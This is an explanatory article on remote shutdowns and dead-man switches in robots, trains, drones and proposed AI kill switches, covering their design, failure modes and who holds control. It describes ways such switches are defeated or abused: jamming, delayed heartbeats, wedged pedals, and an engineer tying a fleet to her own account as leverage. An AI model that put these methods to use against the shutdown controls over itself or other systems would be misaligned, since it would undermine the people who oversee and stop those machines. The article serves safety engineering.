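# Remote shutdown and dead-man switches in deployed machines: how they work, whom they endanger, and when they may be used as leverage

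## What a remote shutdown consists of

Remote shutdown is any means by which someone away from a machine can stop it, limit it or keep it from restarting. Phone owners use it to lock a stolen handset. Robot makers build it in so that a person across the room, or across a city, can halt a machine before it hurts somebody. The popular name is "kill switch", and in 2026 that name became common in arguments about artificial intelligence. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, describe the older industrial use, in refineries and chemical plants where safety systems halt a process once conditions turn hazardous, and the new proposals to require something similar for AI. One such proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress. It would oblige developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. The bill was still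 in committee in mid-September, according to Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

In a factory, the shutdown switch is roughly a single object. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told Hall that a factory has "one big switch" for all its machines. When the person is a few miles from the machine, the switch becomes a small system, with parts that can fail separately and that different people may control.

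### The six parts

Suppose a knee-high delivery robot is carrying groceries along the pavement, mostly steering itself, while an operator in an office watches it over a mobile-phone link. The operator sees it rolling toward an open manhole and presses a button. The button press is the trigger, and the phone network is the channel. A relay on board stops the robot by cutting the current to its wheel motors. The robot ends up stationary with its brakes on, which is its safe state, the condition a machine is meant to reach when stopped. A restart rule requires somebody to check the robot and clear the stop before it moves again. The company that employs the operator is the holder, meaning the person or body able to trigger a shutdown or withhold permission to run.

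The trigger can be a button, a sensor reading, an expiry date, a missed payment, or the absence of a message. The channel is usually the part most exposed to outsiders. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines sold there, remote-controlled machinery must respond only to signals from the intended control units, and a failed wireless connection must not create a hazard.

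How much a remote shutdown stops depends on which component it targets. Feldgoise and colleagues compare cutting power to one AI chip with cutting power to a whole data centre. Both count as kill switches, but the second also stops everyone else's work in the building.

Cutting a machine's power often doesn't make it safe. A four-legged robot uses its motors to stand, so it drops if they lose power. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the documentation for the emergency stop on such a robot, therefore describes two kinds of stop. CUT removes motor power at once, while SETTLE_THEN_CUT has the robot try to come to a halt and sit down first. CUT is better if the robot is crushing someone's hand, but worse if it is halfway up a staircase with someone below. European Union rules require that nothing a machine is holding should fall when the power or network fails, and they exempt machines from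 having an emergency stop where one would not reduce the risk.

Under the European Union's regulation, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only permit restarting. People tend to forget this rule, but a restart can injure someone even after the stop has worked. The University of Hertfordshire's *Releasing the emergency stop* gives instructions for a robot that halts if its wireless emergency stop disconnects. To restart the robot, the user reconnects the device and resets the robot's modules. According to the page, the robot's old destination may still be set, in which case the robot immediately tries to reach it, so the instructions are to clear the surroundings first.

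### Stop commands and dead-man switches

Remote shutdown has two basic designs. A stop command is a message sent to stop a running machine, and it works only if it arrives. A dead-man switch lets a machine run only while a person or signal keeps confirming that it should. In remote machines the confirmation is usually a heartbeat, a short message sent at regular intervals. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, called the timeout, the switch triggers.

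Someone nearby could jam a delivery robot's phone signal with a transmitter just as the robot reaches a crossing.

If the signal is jammed and the cart has only a stop command, the command never arrives and the cart keeps running under its own software. That may be fine, or it may be what the operator wanted to interrupt. If the cart has a dead-man switch, the jamming also blocks the heartbeats, so the timeout runs out and the cart brakes, possibly in the middle of the crossing.

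So the jammer gains something in either case. Against a stop command they gain a veto over stopping. Against a dead-man switch they gain the ability to stop the cart whenever they choose, with no password and no access to the company's systems. Other failures also separate the two designs:

| Event | Cart with only a stop command | Cart with only a dead-man switch |
|---|---|---|
| The operator faints | Keeps going | Stops if the heartbeat depends on the operator; keeps going if an unattended computer sends it |
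| The company's server crashes | Keeps going, with nobody able to stop it remotely | Stops, along with every other cart on that server |
| An intruder can forge the company's messages | The intruder can stop it | The intruder can keep it running after the company has tried to halt it |

A dead-man switch has to guard against forged or outdated heartbeats, because a recording of yesterday's heartbeats, or a batch delayed in the network, could keep a machine running with nobody watching. Engineers deal with this by making each heartbeat different, for example by numbering them. At each check-in, the robot documented by Boston Dynamics sends a new number, which the remote device must return with each binary digit flipped. A wrong answer does not reset the timeout. This confirms that something is answering now but does little to establish who, since anyone who knows the rule can flip the digits.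 Other safeguards have to verify identity.

The same check-in message can serve as a stop command or as part of a dead-man switch. When a remote device checks in with the level NONE, it gives the motors permission to run but does not switch them on. When it checks in with CUT, it commands them to stop. If it stays silent for longer than its timeout, the permission lapses. Designers have a lot of freedom in setting that timeout. For the device that older software versions require, Boston Dynamics caps it at 65,530 seconds, a little over 18 hours. A robot with that setting nominally has a dead-man switch but could keep walking for most of a day after losing contact. From version 3.3 of the software, users can also run the robot without the check-in service. You therefore learn little from hearing that a machine "has a dead-man switch" until you know how it is configured.

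Each design covers a gap in the other, so it makes sense to fit both, and the law already requires this for some machines. The European Union requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if it receives a stop signal or detects no validation signal within a specified time. The second requirement can stop a machine even when no one has attacked it, because tunnels and dead spots interrupt radio links every day, and any interruption longer than the timeout triggers a stop.

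Both designs now appear in proposals for AI. Nitzberg described to Hall a keep-alive signal for data-centre chips, a form of dead-man switch in which the system does not operate unless a message arrives every minute from the authorities, possibly a government.

### Stopping, blocking, slowing and erasing

People use "shut down" for several different actions, and the differences decide who gets hurt and whether anyone can reverse it.

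Stopping a running machine poses the most immediate physical danger, because the machine may be moving, lifting or holding something. Preventing a parked machine from restarting avoids that danger. It can still leave a person stranded or a harvest in the field, but the harm usually develops slowly enough for someone to object or find a substitute. A careful holder of the shutdown control would generally wait until a vehicle is parked before disabling it.

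Slowing leaves the machine working below its normal capacity. A car might be limited to walking pace, for example, or a chip to a fraction of its usual speed. This is often milder than stopping the machine, though a slow vehicle on a fast road is a hazard. Slowing is also harder to recognise than a full stop, because the user may mistake it for a fault.

Erasing or corrupting the machine's software may be impossible to undo remotely. The holder can reverse any of the other actions by sending another message, but after an erasure there may be nothing left on board to receive it, in which case someone has to visit the machine or replace it. Similarly, an owner can lock a lost phone and later unlock it, but a remote wipe removes the data for good unless a copy exists elsewhere. The three verbs in the AI Kill Switch Act, "throttle", "suspend" and "shut down", cover slowing and stopping, and none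 requires deletion.

### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

Dead-man switches are much older than radio control. Electric trains, which arrived at the end of the nineteenth century, needed no fireman to shovel coal, so the driver was alone in the cab. If the driver collapsed, nobody could brake. How It Works' *What is the dead man's handle?* describes the remedy, a flat knob on top of the controller handle, set on a spring weak enough for the driver's hand to hold down without effort. When the hand lifted, the current cut out and the brakes came on.

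A dead-man switch is a fail-safe device: when its signal is lost, it does the less harmful thing. For a train, that usually means stopping. But a train's knob or pedal detects only pressure, which does not prove that the driver is awake. On 31 January 2003, near Waterfall, south of Sydney, a driver had a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his slumped body kept the dead-man pedal down. The train derailed on a curve at high speed. Seven people died, including the driver, and 40 more were injured.

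Vigilance devices close that gap by requiring a regular change instead of steady pressure. Rail Cargo Group's *safety driving circuit or the dead mans handle* describes a locomotive pedal that the driver stands on and must briefly release every 30 seconds. An unconscious driver can hold a pedal down but is very unlikely to release it and press it again on schedule. The robot's changing challenge number serves the same purpose. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005) adds a further safeguard by requiring the safety system to be working before the train can start.

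A fail-deadly device causes harm when its signal is lost. It can use the same mechanism as a fail-safe device. A spring-loaded knob connected to a bomb instead of a brake sets off an explosion when its holder lets go. People build such devices so that an attacker gains nothing by killing or disabling the holder.

The best-known example is a Soviet system called Dead Hand. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes notes of a 1992 interview in which Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, described it. He said that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the system, even if every command centre and every leader had been destroyed. It would then launch several command rockets, which would transmit launch codes to all the remaining missiles without anyone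 needing to push a button. Asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and was "to be activated only during a crisis".

The claim about the button is probably wrong, or at least describes a design that the Soviets never adopted. David Hoffman, in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, says that they considered a fully automatic system but rejected it and built Perimeter instead. After officials turned it on, Perimeter used seismic, radiation and pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found them, it tried to reach the political and military leadership. Retaliation required both the sensor readings and silence from the leaders, and even then, ABC News reports, the process was not totally automatic. This account draws on Valery Yarynich, who helped build the system, and seems more reliable on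 the disputed point. Both accounts say that the system was meant for a crisis and stayed off until then. They also agree that it sensed radiation and pressure, but Korobushin's account lists light as the third signal, while ABC News lists seismic shock.

Perimeter could be defended on safety grounds, because a leader who knew that retaliation was assured did not have to fire on the first doubtful radar warning.

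Which label applies depends on what the machine is doing when the mechanism triggers. Braking is the safe response for a train on open track but may be the wrong one for a train in a burning tunnel.

### The holders

Several parties may be able to stop the same machine. The operator runs it day to day, but the owner may be a different company, and a lender who financed the purchase may want a way to disable it if the payments stop. The manufacturer often keeps access for updates and repairs. If the machine depends on an AI model running on someone else's servers, the model's developer can withdraw it. A state can order any of these parties to stop the machine, or try to stop it directly. Anyone who breaks into one of their systems also gains the ability to stop the machine, until they lose access.

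Feldgoise and colleagues call those with technical control over a kill switch "intervention owners", and note that they may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Legal authority is a separate matter. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could both swiftly and lawfully cut off electricity to a dangerous AI system as a last resort. Cutting grid power might also fail to stop the system, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection.

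It has been unclear who should be on the list since at least 2017. In CNN's *Killing the immortal*, an article on robots from that year, the philosopher Patrick Lin called kill switches a "no-brainer", but it was unclear whether governments or owners would control them. The article also covered a European police network's proposal, revealed in 2014, for a device that would let officers stop cars remotely; by 2017 nothing was under way. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, still finds it unclear who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

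The question would matter less if the holder and the user were always the same person. A phone owner who locks a stolen phone loses nothing by it, and the thief is left with a phone that doesn't work. CNN reported that iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the year after Apple introduced the feature, though we can't tell from a before-and-after comparison how much of the fall was due to the lock. A driver who lets go of the handle stops their own train. In both cases, most of the interests at stake belong to the person who decides.

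The incentives of whoever holds the switch depend on how much they lose when the machine stops. A holder who earns money from the running machine may stop it too rarely. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that shutting down an AI system hurts a company's operations and competitive position, so AI companies have reason not to use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build. A holder who loses little is tempted to stop the machine too readily. If a lender or manufacturer disables a tractor in harvest week, almost all of the loss falls on the farmer, who knows this when the next bill or contract arrives. The ability to shut the machine down therefore gives the lender or manufacturer bargaining power, called leverage, even if nobody makes a threat.

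A dead-man switch can strengthen the holder's position further. To use a stop command, the holder has to act at an identifiable moment, and a court or newspaper can ask about it. With a dead-man switch, the holder only has to stop renewing permission and can describe the result as a lapse. Safety rules sometimes create this dependence on purpose. Where autonomous mobile machinery has a remote supervisory function, the European Union requires that the machine be unable to operate while that function is inactive. The regulation allows the supervisor to use the function only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while able to see the machine's movement and working area. Those limits restrain a careless supervisor but do much less about one who has a reason to withhold supervision.

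## Dead-man switches: stopping when a signal is lost

A dead-man switch can fail by letting a machine run after its operator has gone, or by stopping a machine that is still under control. A switch that acts quickly gives an uncontrolled machine less time to do damage, but it also stops more machines unnecessarily.

### Levers and pedals

The oldest dead-man switches respond to force. In the Tangara, the Sydney commuter train that crashed near Waterfall in 2003, the driver had to hold either a foot pedal in a central position or a twist grip on the power controller. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, pressing the pedal too lightly or too hard cut the power and applied the emergency brakes.

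In principle, then, the pedal should have detected a slumped driver, whether his feet slid off it or pressed down on it. Investigators later found that setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons on the trains they tested, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. Forty newtons is the weight of about 4 kilograms, and a large person's resting legs weigh much more. In simulator tests, volunteers of the driver's height and weight pretended to be unconscious, and the weight of their legs alone could hold the pedal set.

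An instructor had reported this problem in November 1988, the year the trains entered service. In 1991 the manufacturer replied that it could happen in theory, but only with a driver heavier than 115 kilograms; the driver who died at Waterfall weighed about 118 kilograms.

People also defeat these pedals on purpose. Some Tangara drivers wedged the stick of a signal flag between the desk and the pedal, and investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 carriages they sampled, though maintenance staff may have made some of them. In 1986 a freight train ran past stop signals near Hinton, Alberta, and hit a passenger train, killing 23 people. Foisy (1986), the judge who led the inquiry, found in *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* that engineers routinely disabled the pedal, which took only a weight. Crews, unions, managers and the regulator had long known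 about it. Discomfort is one likely reason. Tangara drivers had complained of something like repetitive strain injury, and a switch that takes more effort to hold gives even an alert driver more reason to jam it.

The Canadian railway was already replacing the pedal with a vigilance device, which requires the engineer to touch one of six main controls or a reset button at regular intervals. The freight train's second locomotive had the device, but its lead locomotive had only the pedal.

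The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *49 CFR 229*, calls such a device an alerter. If the engineer changes none of the monitored controls within a set time, the alerter sounds and flashes alarms, and if the engineer still does nothing, it brakes the train to a stop. For speeds of 20 mph and above, the 2013 edition sets the warning cycle, in seconds, at 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take 10 seconds. That comes to 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. Leaving aside the 10-second tolerance, the train covers two-thirds of a mile per cycle at any speed the formula applies to.

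Two-thirds of a mile is far enough to be dangerous if the track curves sharply. A study of the Waterfall crash concluded that a vigilance control, the Australian name for an alerter, would have braked the train in time. The investigators still did not accept it as a complete substitute for the pedal, because on another stretch of line a train could reach overturning speed within one cycle of the control. Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB, has also warned that vigilance controls may work less well on city railways, where trains run close together and drivers are already busy.

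### Three-position switches

People who program industrial robots often have to stand inside the safety fence, next to a moving arm. They carry a teaching pendant, a handheld controller for moving the robot and recording its positions. The pendant has an enabling switch that they must keep half-pressed.

*What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a guide from the manufacturer IDEC, describes a switch that is off when released, on when squeezed lightly, and off again when squeezed hard. The third position is there because a person startled by the robot may drop the pendant or clench it, and nobody can predict which. An ordinary dead-man lever would stop the robot if dropped but keep it moving if clenched, just when the robot was about to hit someone.

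A US robot safety standard quoted in *Operation of enabling switches* gives the same reason and attributes it to tests of human reactions. The international rule quoted there also requires the switch to stay off as it passes back through its middle position when the hand relaxes from a hard squeeze. Otherwise, a worker who clenched and then let go would briefly allow the robot to move again.

IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2020), the international standard for these switches, requires a separate control to start the robot once the switch has given that permission. The switch itself can also fail, since electrical contacts can weld shut, so manufacturers fit two contacts and design the machine to stop if their signals differ. Universal Robots' *Three Position Enabling Device* lets the two signals differ for up to one second, presumably because two mechanical contacts never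 close at exactly the same moment.

These switches do not stop the machine if a worker freezes without changing their grip. The remaining protection is a limit on the machine's speed, which OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, puts at 250 millimetres per second in manual mode. This is meant to be slow enough for a person to get out of the way.

A dead-man switch also has to be connected to work. ABB fits one to every pendant of a certain type, but the switch is inactive on the company's IRB 14000 robot. Someone who had learned on a different ABB robot could squeeze or release the switch on the same pendant, expecting the robot to stop, and it would keep moving.

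### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a dead-man switch for software. It counts down inside the controller, and the program has to keep resetting it. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and restarts the processor. In the chips that Microchip's *Watchdog Timer* describes, the period can range from 8 milliseconds to 8 seconds, and the timer has its own clock, so it keeps running if the main clock fails.

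Programmers often reset a watchdog from an interrupt, a small routine that the hardware runs at fixed times whatever else is happening, because it is convenient. *Top Two Mistakes with Watchdog Timers* (Koopman, 2010) lists this as one of the two mistakes. The interrupt can keep running after the main program has hung, so the watchdog never expires. Like the flag stick under the desk, this defeats the safeguard, though the programmer doesn't intend it to.

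*Toyota's killer firmware*, an article for electronics engineers, reports that a timer interrupt alone was enough to satisfy the watchdog in Toyota's electronic throttle system. It also reports that a single task, or sub-program, handled all the fail-safes, from the limp-home modes to engine shutdown, so if that task died, none of the fail-safes would work. This shows a weakness in the design, but doesn't by itself show that any car sped up because of it.

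It is better for every task to take part in resetting the watchdog, as Koopman (2014) recommends in *Proper Watchdog Timer Use*. In a typical version, each task sets a flag when it finishes a round of work. A supervising routine resets the watchdog only if all the flags are set, then clears them for the next round, so one dead task is enough to trigger the timer.

Some watchdogs accept a reset only within a set time window, so one that comes too early also counts as a failure. This catches a program stuck in a tight loop that includes the reset instruction.

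Restarting the processor may leave the machine in a bad state, for instance if an arm is holding something heavy while its controller reboots. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded systems, describes a chip that gives a warning interrupt just before the restart, leaving time to put the machine in a safe state. The chip's manufacturer suggests using that interrupt to reset the watchdog, which seems to encourage the mistake that Koopman describes.

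Even a well-built watchdog detects only whether the software is running on schedule, so it will not stop a program that runs on time but steers the machine into a wall.

### Radio heartbeats

A machine controlled by radio relies on a heartbeat signal instead of a hand on a lever. The watchdog mistake can also occur in the operator's console. Suppose one program on the console sends the heartbeats and another handles the video and the stop button. If the video program freezes, the heartbeats continue, and the robot keeps rolling while its operator looks at an old picture and presses a button that does nothing. As inside the controller, the solution is to send a heartbeat only when the video and the stop button have both checked in.

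The designer then has to choose a timeout. Say the console sends a heartbeat every *d* seconds and the robot stops after *k* misses in a row. Say also that the network loses each message with probability *p*, independently of the others. A false stop happens when one message arrives and the next *k* all fail to. The chance of that sequence beginning at any given message is (1 − p)pᵏ, so over N messages the expected number of false stops is about

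N(1 − p)pᵏ.

If the link really does fail, the robot keeps moving until the timeout and then brakes. At speed *v* and with deceleration *a*, it travels up to

v·k·d + v²/(2a).

Suppose the delivery robot is again travelling at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It is sent a heartbeat every 0.1 seconds, or 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, and the network loses 1% of them. If the robot stops after three misses in a row, it makes about one false stop every three or four shifts and travels 1.6 metres after losing the link. If it waits for five misses, it makes about one false stop every 35,000 shifts and travels 2.0 metres.

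An extra 40 centimetres seems well worth a ten-thousandfold reduction in false stops. A company with a thousand robots would accept the extra distance at once, because at three misses its fleet would make about 285 false stops every shift.

This trade-off depends on the losses being independent, and radio losses generally aren't. They come in bursts because their causes last longer than a tenth of a second. For example, a robot may pass behind a lorry, its phone connection may move from one mast to the next, or a nearby transmitter may briefly drown out its signal. After one lost message, the next is much more likely to be lost than usual.

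If the model keeps the overall loss at 1% but gives each message that follows a lost one a 50% chance of being lost too, the network still loses 2,880 messages a shift, now in about 1,440 bursts that average only two messages each. A quarter of those bursts last at least three messages, and a sixteenth last at least five.

| Misses before stopping | Timeout | False stops a shift, independent losses | False stops a shift, losses in bursts | Distance after link loss |
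|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.29 | 360 | 1.6 m |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.00003 | 90 | 2.0 m |
| 12 | 1.2 s | practically none | 0.7 | 3.4 m |

A robot that stops 90 times a shift is useless. It may also be dangerous, as robotaxis have been when they stopped in live traffic. To get below one false stop a shift, the designer has to wait for twelve misses and accept 3.4 metres of travel. The 50% figure is invented, and a real designer would measure the bursts along the route. But the simple formula will nearly always be too optimistic, often by a factor of thousands.

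Sending heartbeats more often doesn't prevent the false stops that bursts cause. Suppose the designer sends them five times as often and waits for fifteen misses instead of three, which keeps the timeout at 0.3 seconds. If losses were independent, false stops would all but disappear. But a lorry that blocks the signal for half a second blocks 25 of the faster heartbeats as easily as five of the slower ones, so the machine stops at either rate. A second link helps if it fails for different reasons, as another phone network might.

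The distance formula also leaves out slopes, wet ground and the time the brakes take to engage. The braking term grows with the square of the speed, so the timeout accounts for a smaller share of the stopping distance in fast machines. At 10 metres per second with the same brakes, the robot would need 25 metres just to brake, and raising the timeout from three misses to five would lengthen a 28-metre stop by only 2 metres.

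### When a drone loses its link

A wheeled robot can usually brake and wait, but a drone that cuts its motors falls, so it needs a routine for losing its link. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, lists the possible responses from least to most severe. The drone can ignore the loss, give a warning, hold its position, return to its starting point, land where it is, stop its motors at once, or shut down its controls altogether and perhaps open a parachute.

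By default, PX4 uses two delays for most of these failures. During the first, the drone keeps flying according to the last stick position it received, so PX4 recommends keeping that delay short. *Failsafe configuration*, by the drone-kit maker COEX, recommends half a second, in which a drone moving at 10 metres per second would cover 5 metres. When the first delay ends, a multicopter hovers and a fixed-wing aircraft circles, in case the pilot reconnects. If the second delay runs out, the drone returns or lands. PX4 suggests a longer second delay for long-range flights, where brief dropouts are common.

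This avoids much of the trade-off between false stops and stopping distance. The mild response starts quickly and the drastic one follows only if the signal stays lost, so most dropouts cause only a few seconds of hovering. The delivery robot could do something similar. Suppose it began slowing to 0.5 metres per second after three misses and stopped fully only after twelve. Under the burst model, it would start to slow about 360 times per shift, usually for a fraction of a second, but would still make fewer than one false stop per shift. After a real loss of the link it would travel about 1.7 metres, half as far as if it had stayed at full speed until the twelfth miss.

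The right final action depends on what is below the drone. Landing at once is sensible over an empty field but bad over a motorway or a lake. Returning home uses battery and requires both the drone's current position and its home position. If the global position is unavailable, PX4 tries to land instead, and if there is no usable position estimate, it descends. Hovering can't go on indefinitely because a low battery triggers its own failsafe. When two failsafes trigger together, PX4 takes the more severe action.

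Users have to choose a drone's lost-link response before take-off, and they can turn it off in selected flight modes. That can be reasonable, because a survey drone following a stored route may be safer finishing it than landing in a wood when the pilot's transmitter drops out.

Recovery can also be dangerous, because the failsafe ends when the signal returns. NXP warns users of its drone kit not to pick the drone up while a failsafe is active, because the motors might start spinning again. They should disarm it first. Automatic recovery limits the disruption from short dropouts, but it endangers anyone who assumes that a drone on the ground has finished flying.

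### Jammed, copied and delayed signals

Encrypting the heartbeats doesn't protect a dead-man switch from jamming, because a jammer doesn't need to read or forge them. A second link helps because the attacker then has to block both.

The lost-link routine determines what an attacker gains by jamming a drone. If the drone is set to return and only the pilot's signal is jammed, it flies home, which does little to help someone steal it. If its satellite navigation is jammed too, it may be unable to find its way back and may come down near where it was. An attacker who wants to take the drone, or make it land on something, would therefore try to jam both.

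Numbering heartbeats protects against copied ones only if an attacker can't forge the numbers. Usually, the console and the robot share a secret key, which the console uses to calculate a short code from each number. The console sends the number and code together, and the robot checks the code and rejects any number it has already seen.

Delay is harder to defend against. An attacker between the console and the robot could pass on the genuine heartbeats every 0.11 seconds instead of every 0.10. Each message would have a valid code and a fresh number, and none would arrive late enough to cause a timeout. But after 100 seconds, the robot would be receiving heartbeats about 9 seconds old. If the operator then fainted, the robot would keep going for those 9 seconds before the timeout began.

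A changing challenge number, like the one the Boston Dynamics robot sends, prevents this if the robot accepts only replies that arrive within the timeout. If each reply must also carry a code calculated with the shared key, it can only have come from the right console. The code doesn't show that a competent person is at the console, so the heartbeat should depend on some action by the operator.

### Switches tied to one person

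The devices described so far monitor whether somebody is doing a task, regardless of who it is. When a train driver goes off shift, the next driver puts a foot on the same pedal and the train runs.

The same parts can also monitor one particular person. Suppose an engineer called Alice sets up a fleet of robots so that the heartbeats continue only while her company account is active, or only if she types in a password every Friday. This is a poor safety device, because the robots stop if Alice dies or loses her job, even with six trained colleagues watching them, and keep going when she is employed and logged in but asleep.

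It does protect Alice well, because her employer can't get rid of her without losing the robots. At least one programmer has tied destructive code to his own work account.

Dependence on one person can also arise by accident. An engineer may run the heartbeat server under her own login because that is the quickest way to get it working. When she later leaves and the IT department closes her account, the fleet stops. But an engineer who notices such a dependency and keeps quiet about it has leverage over her employer, which may not find out until it tries to replace her.

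An operator should have to sign in before supervising a robot, and the robot should stop if they sign out and nobody takes over. But another qualified person should be able to take over without the first operator's help. The same applies to organisations, including whichever one would send the keep-alive signals proposed for AI chips. A company can test this fairly cheaply by parking the machines somewhere safe, suspending the operator's account for a day, and seeing whether colleagues can restart the machines.

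## Stop commands and manufacturers' remote access in robots and vehicles

Many machines can receive a stop command over two separate links. One runs from a red button that engineers designed and tested as a safety device. The other is the connection the manufacturer uses to update software and find faults, which may also be able to stop the machine, though it wasn't built for that.

### The three stop categories

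An emergency stop doesn't always cut the power at once. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for the company's robot arms. In category 0, the power goes off immediately. In category 1, the robot brakes under control and the power goes off once it has stopped. In category 2, the robot brakes the same way, but the power stays on.

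A Category 0 stop, which cuts power, is the simplest because a relay can do it even if the software has crashed, but an arm without power can't steer. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path and could then hit something it would otherwise have missed. The company uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of the controller has a fault, which is when the controller can least be trusted to brake.

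A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, but it depends on the motors and controller working for a moment longer. A time limit reduces that dependence. On ABB's IRC5 controller, the motors have about one second to stop the robot before the power goes off, according to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

Category 2 suits an arm that has to hold a part in place and then carry on. *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules it out for emergency stops. The motors still have power, so a fault could set them moving again. The European Union allows this kind of stop for operational reasons if the machine keeps checking that it hasn't moved.

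### Stopping by radio

A radio remote relies on more parts to stop a machine than a wired button does. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017), the international standard for wireless machine controls, calls a stop command an "active stop" and a stop caused by a lost signal a "passive stop". It requires every system to have an automatic stop and at least one manual stop. Some remotes trigger the manual stop by ceasing to transmit, which is slower because the receiver reacts only after a timeout.

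The standard recommends a timeout of no more than half a second, which is short for a machine on a phone network. In the earlier example of a delivery robot that lost messages in bursts, a half-second timeout caused 90 false stops per shift. The recommendation suits a crane driver walking beside the load much better than an operator on the other side of the city.

No single fault may disable a safety stop. Where practicable, the system must also detect a fault by the next time someone needs the stop. Without that check, one of a receiver's two relays could stay welded shut for years, unnoticed until the other failed too.

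Interference can also garble a message so that it looks like a different, valid one. Under the standard, manufacturers must assume that one bit in a thousand arrives wrong unless they can prove a lower error rate. One way to comply is to keep the chance of an undetected error below one in 100 million per message. At that limit, a machine that receives ten messages a second (36,000 an hour) could still accept a garbled one about every 2,800 hours.

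The standard therefore sets a further limit for safety functions. The rate of undetected errors per hour is

Λ = R × ν × b,

where *R* is the chance of an undetected error in one message, *ν* is the maximum number of safety-related messages an hour, and *b* is the number of receivers listening. This rate must stay below 1% of the dangerous failure rate specified for the function. If a stop may fail dangerously once in a million hours, garbled messages may account for one failure in 100 million hours. With 36,000 messages an hour and one receiver, *R* has to be below about one in 3.6 trillion.

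Some stop buttons on remote controls work only while that remote is in control of the machine. Such a button may be red but may not have a yellow background, because red on yellow marks an emergency stop, which has to work at all times. Otherwise somebody could mistake it for an emergency stop and press it on a spare remote that can't stop the machine.

After an emergency stop, a person has to reset each remote whose stop button was pressed. When a lost connection returns, the receiver ignores movement commands until it has received a neutral message, one with no movement commands. This protects people near a crane if its driver is still pushing the joystick when the signal comes back.

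Most of these rules deal with accidents. Address codes prevent a remote from moving the neighbouring crane, and error checks catch interference, but neither keeps out somebody who copies the code. The 2017 standard calls for a key switch or an access code only where there is a need to prevent unauthorised use. A draft revision, IEC (2025), adds cybersecurity requirements.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

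Cutting the power makes most robot arms safer because their bases are bolted to the floor. But a humanoid robot, like the four-legged robot described earlier, drops if its motors lose power. *Beyond the Collision*, an article in the engineering trade magazine *Machine Design*, warns that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the danger. Suppose a humanoid 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kilograms loses power while standing and topples like a stiff pole. Its head reaches the ground at

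v = √(3gh) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second,

which is 28 times OSHA's limit for a robot arm in manual mode. From a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. That may be enough for an alert adult who is facing the robot, but probably not for someone kneeling beside it with a screwdriver. A real robot with limp joints would crumple, so it would probably land more slowly and closer to its feet.

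One alternative is to stiffen the joints instead of releasing them. The emergency stop on a legged robot from Rainbow Robotics puts every joint into high damping. The joints then resist being pushed and stop responding to commands, so the robot should sink rather than drop. The company tells users to allow up to about a metre for it to stop on flat ground, and more on slopes.

The other alternative is a category 1 stop, such as the SETTLE_THEN_CUT command on the Boston Dynamics robot. In a talk reported by Tech Briefs, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid manufacturer Agility Robotics, complained that the humanoid industry lacked even a basic red stop button. Agility's *Built for the Real World* describes how the company gave its robot Digit a category 1 stop that also triggers if communication fails. Agility decided that this was not enough to protect people nearby, so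 every humanoid it has deployed works behind physical barriers.

That caution seems right, since a controlled stop needs a working balance system, and that system may be what has failed. If it has, the machine can fall whether the power is cut or left on, and the only protection left is to keep people out of its reach.

The problem also complicates a popular proposal for AI-driven robots. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, calls for a physical emergency brake that can stop a robot when its AI fails. On a humanoid, the brake could block commands from the AI model while leaving a simpler balance controller running until the robot has sat down. Such a brake would be more complicated than a relay, and someone would have to show that the balance controller keeps working when the AI model fails.

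In mid-2026 there was still no finished international safety standard for robots that balance actively and could become unstable without power. ISO, the international standards organisation, had a committee draft for industrial robots of this kind, ISO/CD 25785-1. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a European and German standard. The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to robots in homes. It also leaves out any robot whose speed and direction an operator fully controls.

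### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is already law but applies only from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks, still gave that date in August 2026. Detailed requirements for AI systems that perform safety functions will follow in a supplementary act due by August 2028.

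Manufacturers' associations asked the European Commission to postpone some of the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they argued that the supporting standards would arrive too late and that complying would cost more than a million euros per machine platform. The European Trade Union Confederation replied that the hazards of remote access were not new, and that companies that had done nothing so far would still do nothing if given more time. EUROGIP's August summary of the regulation mentions no such postponement.

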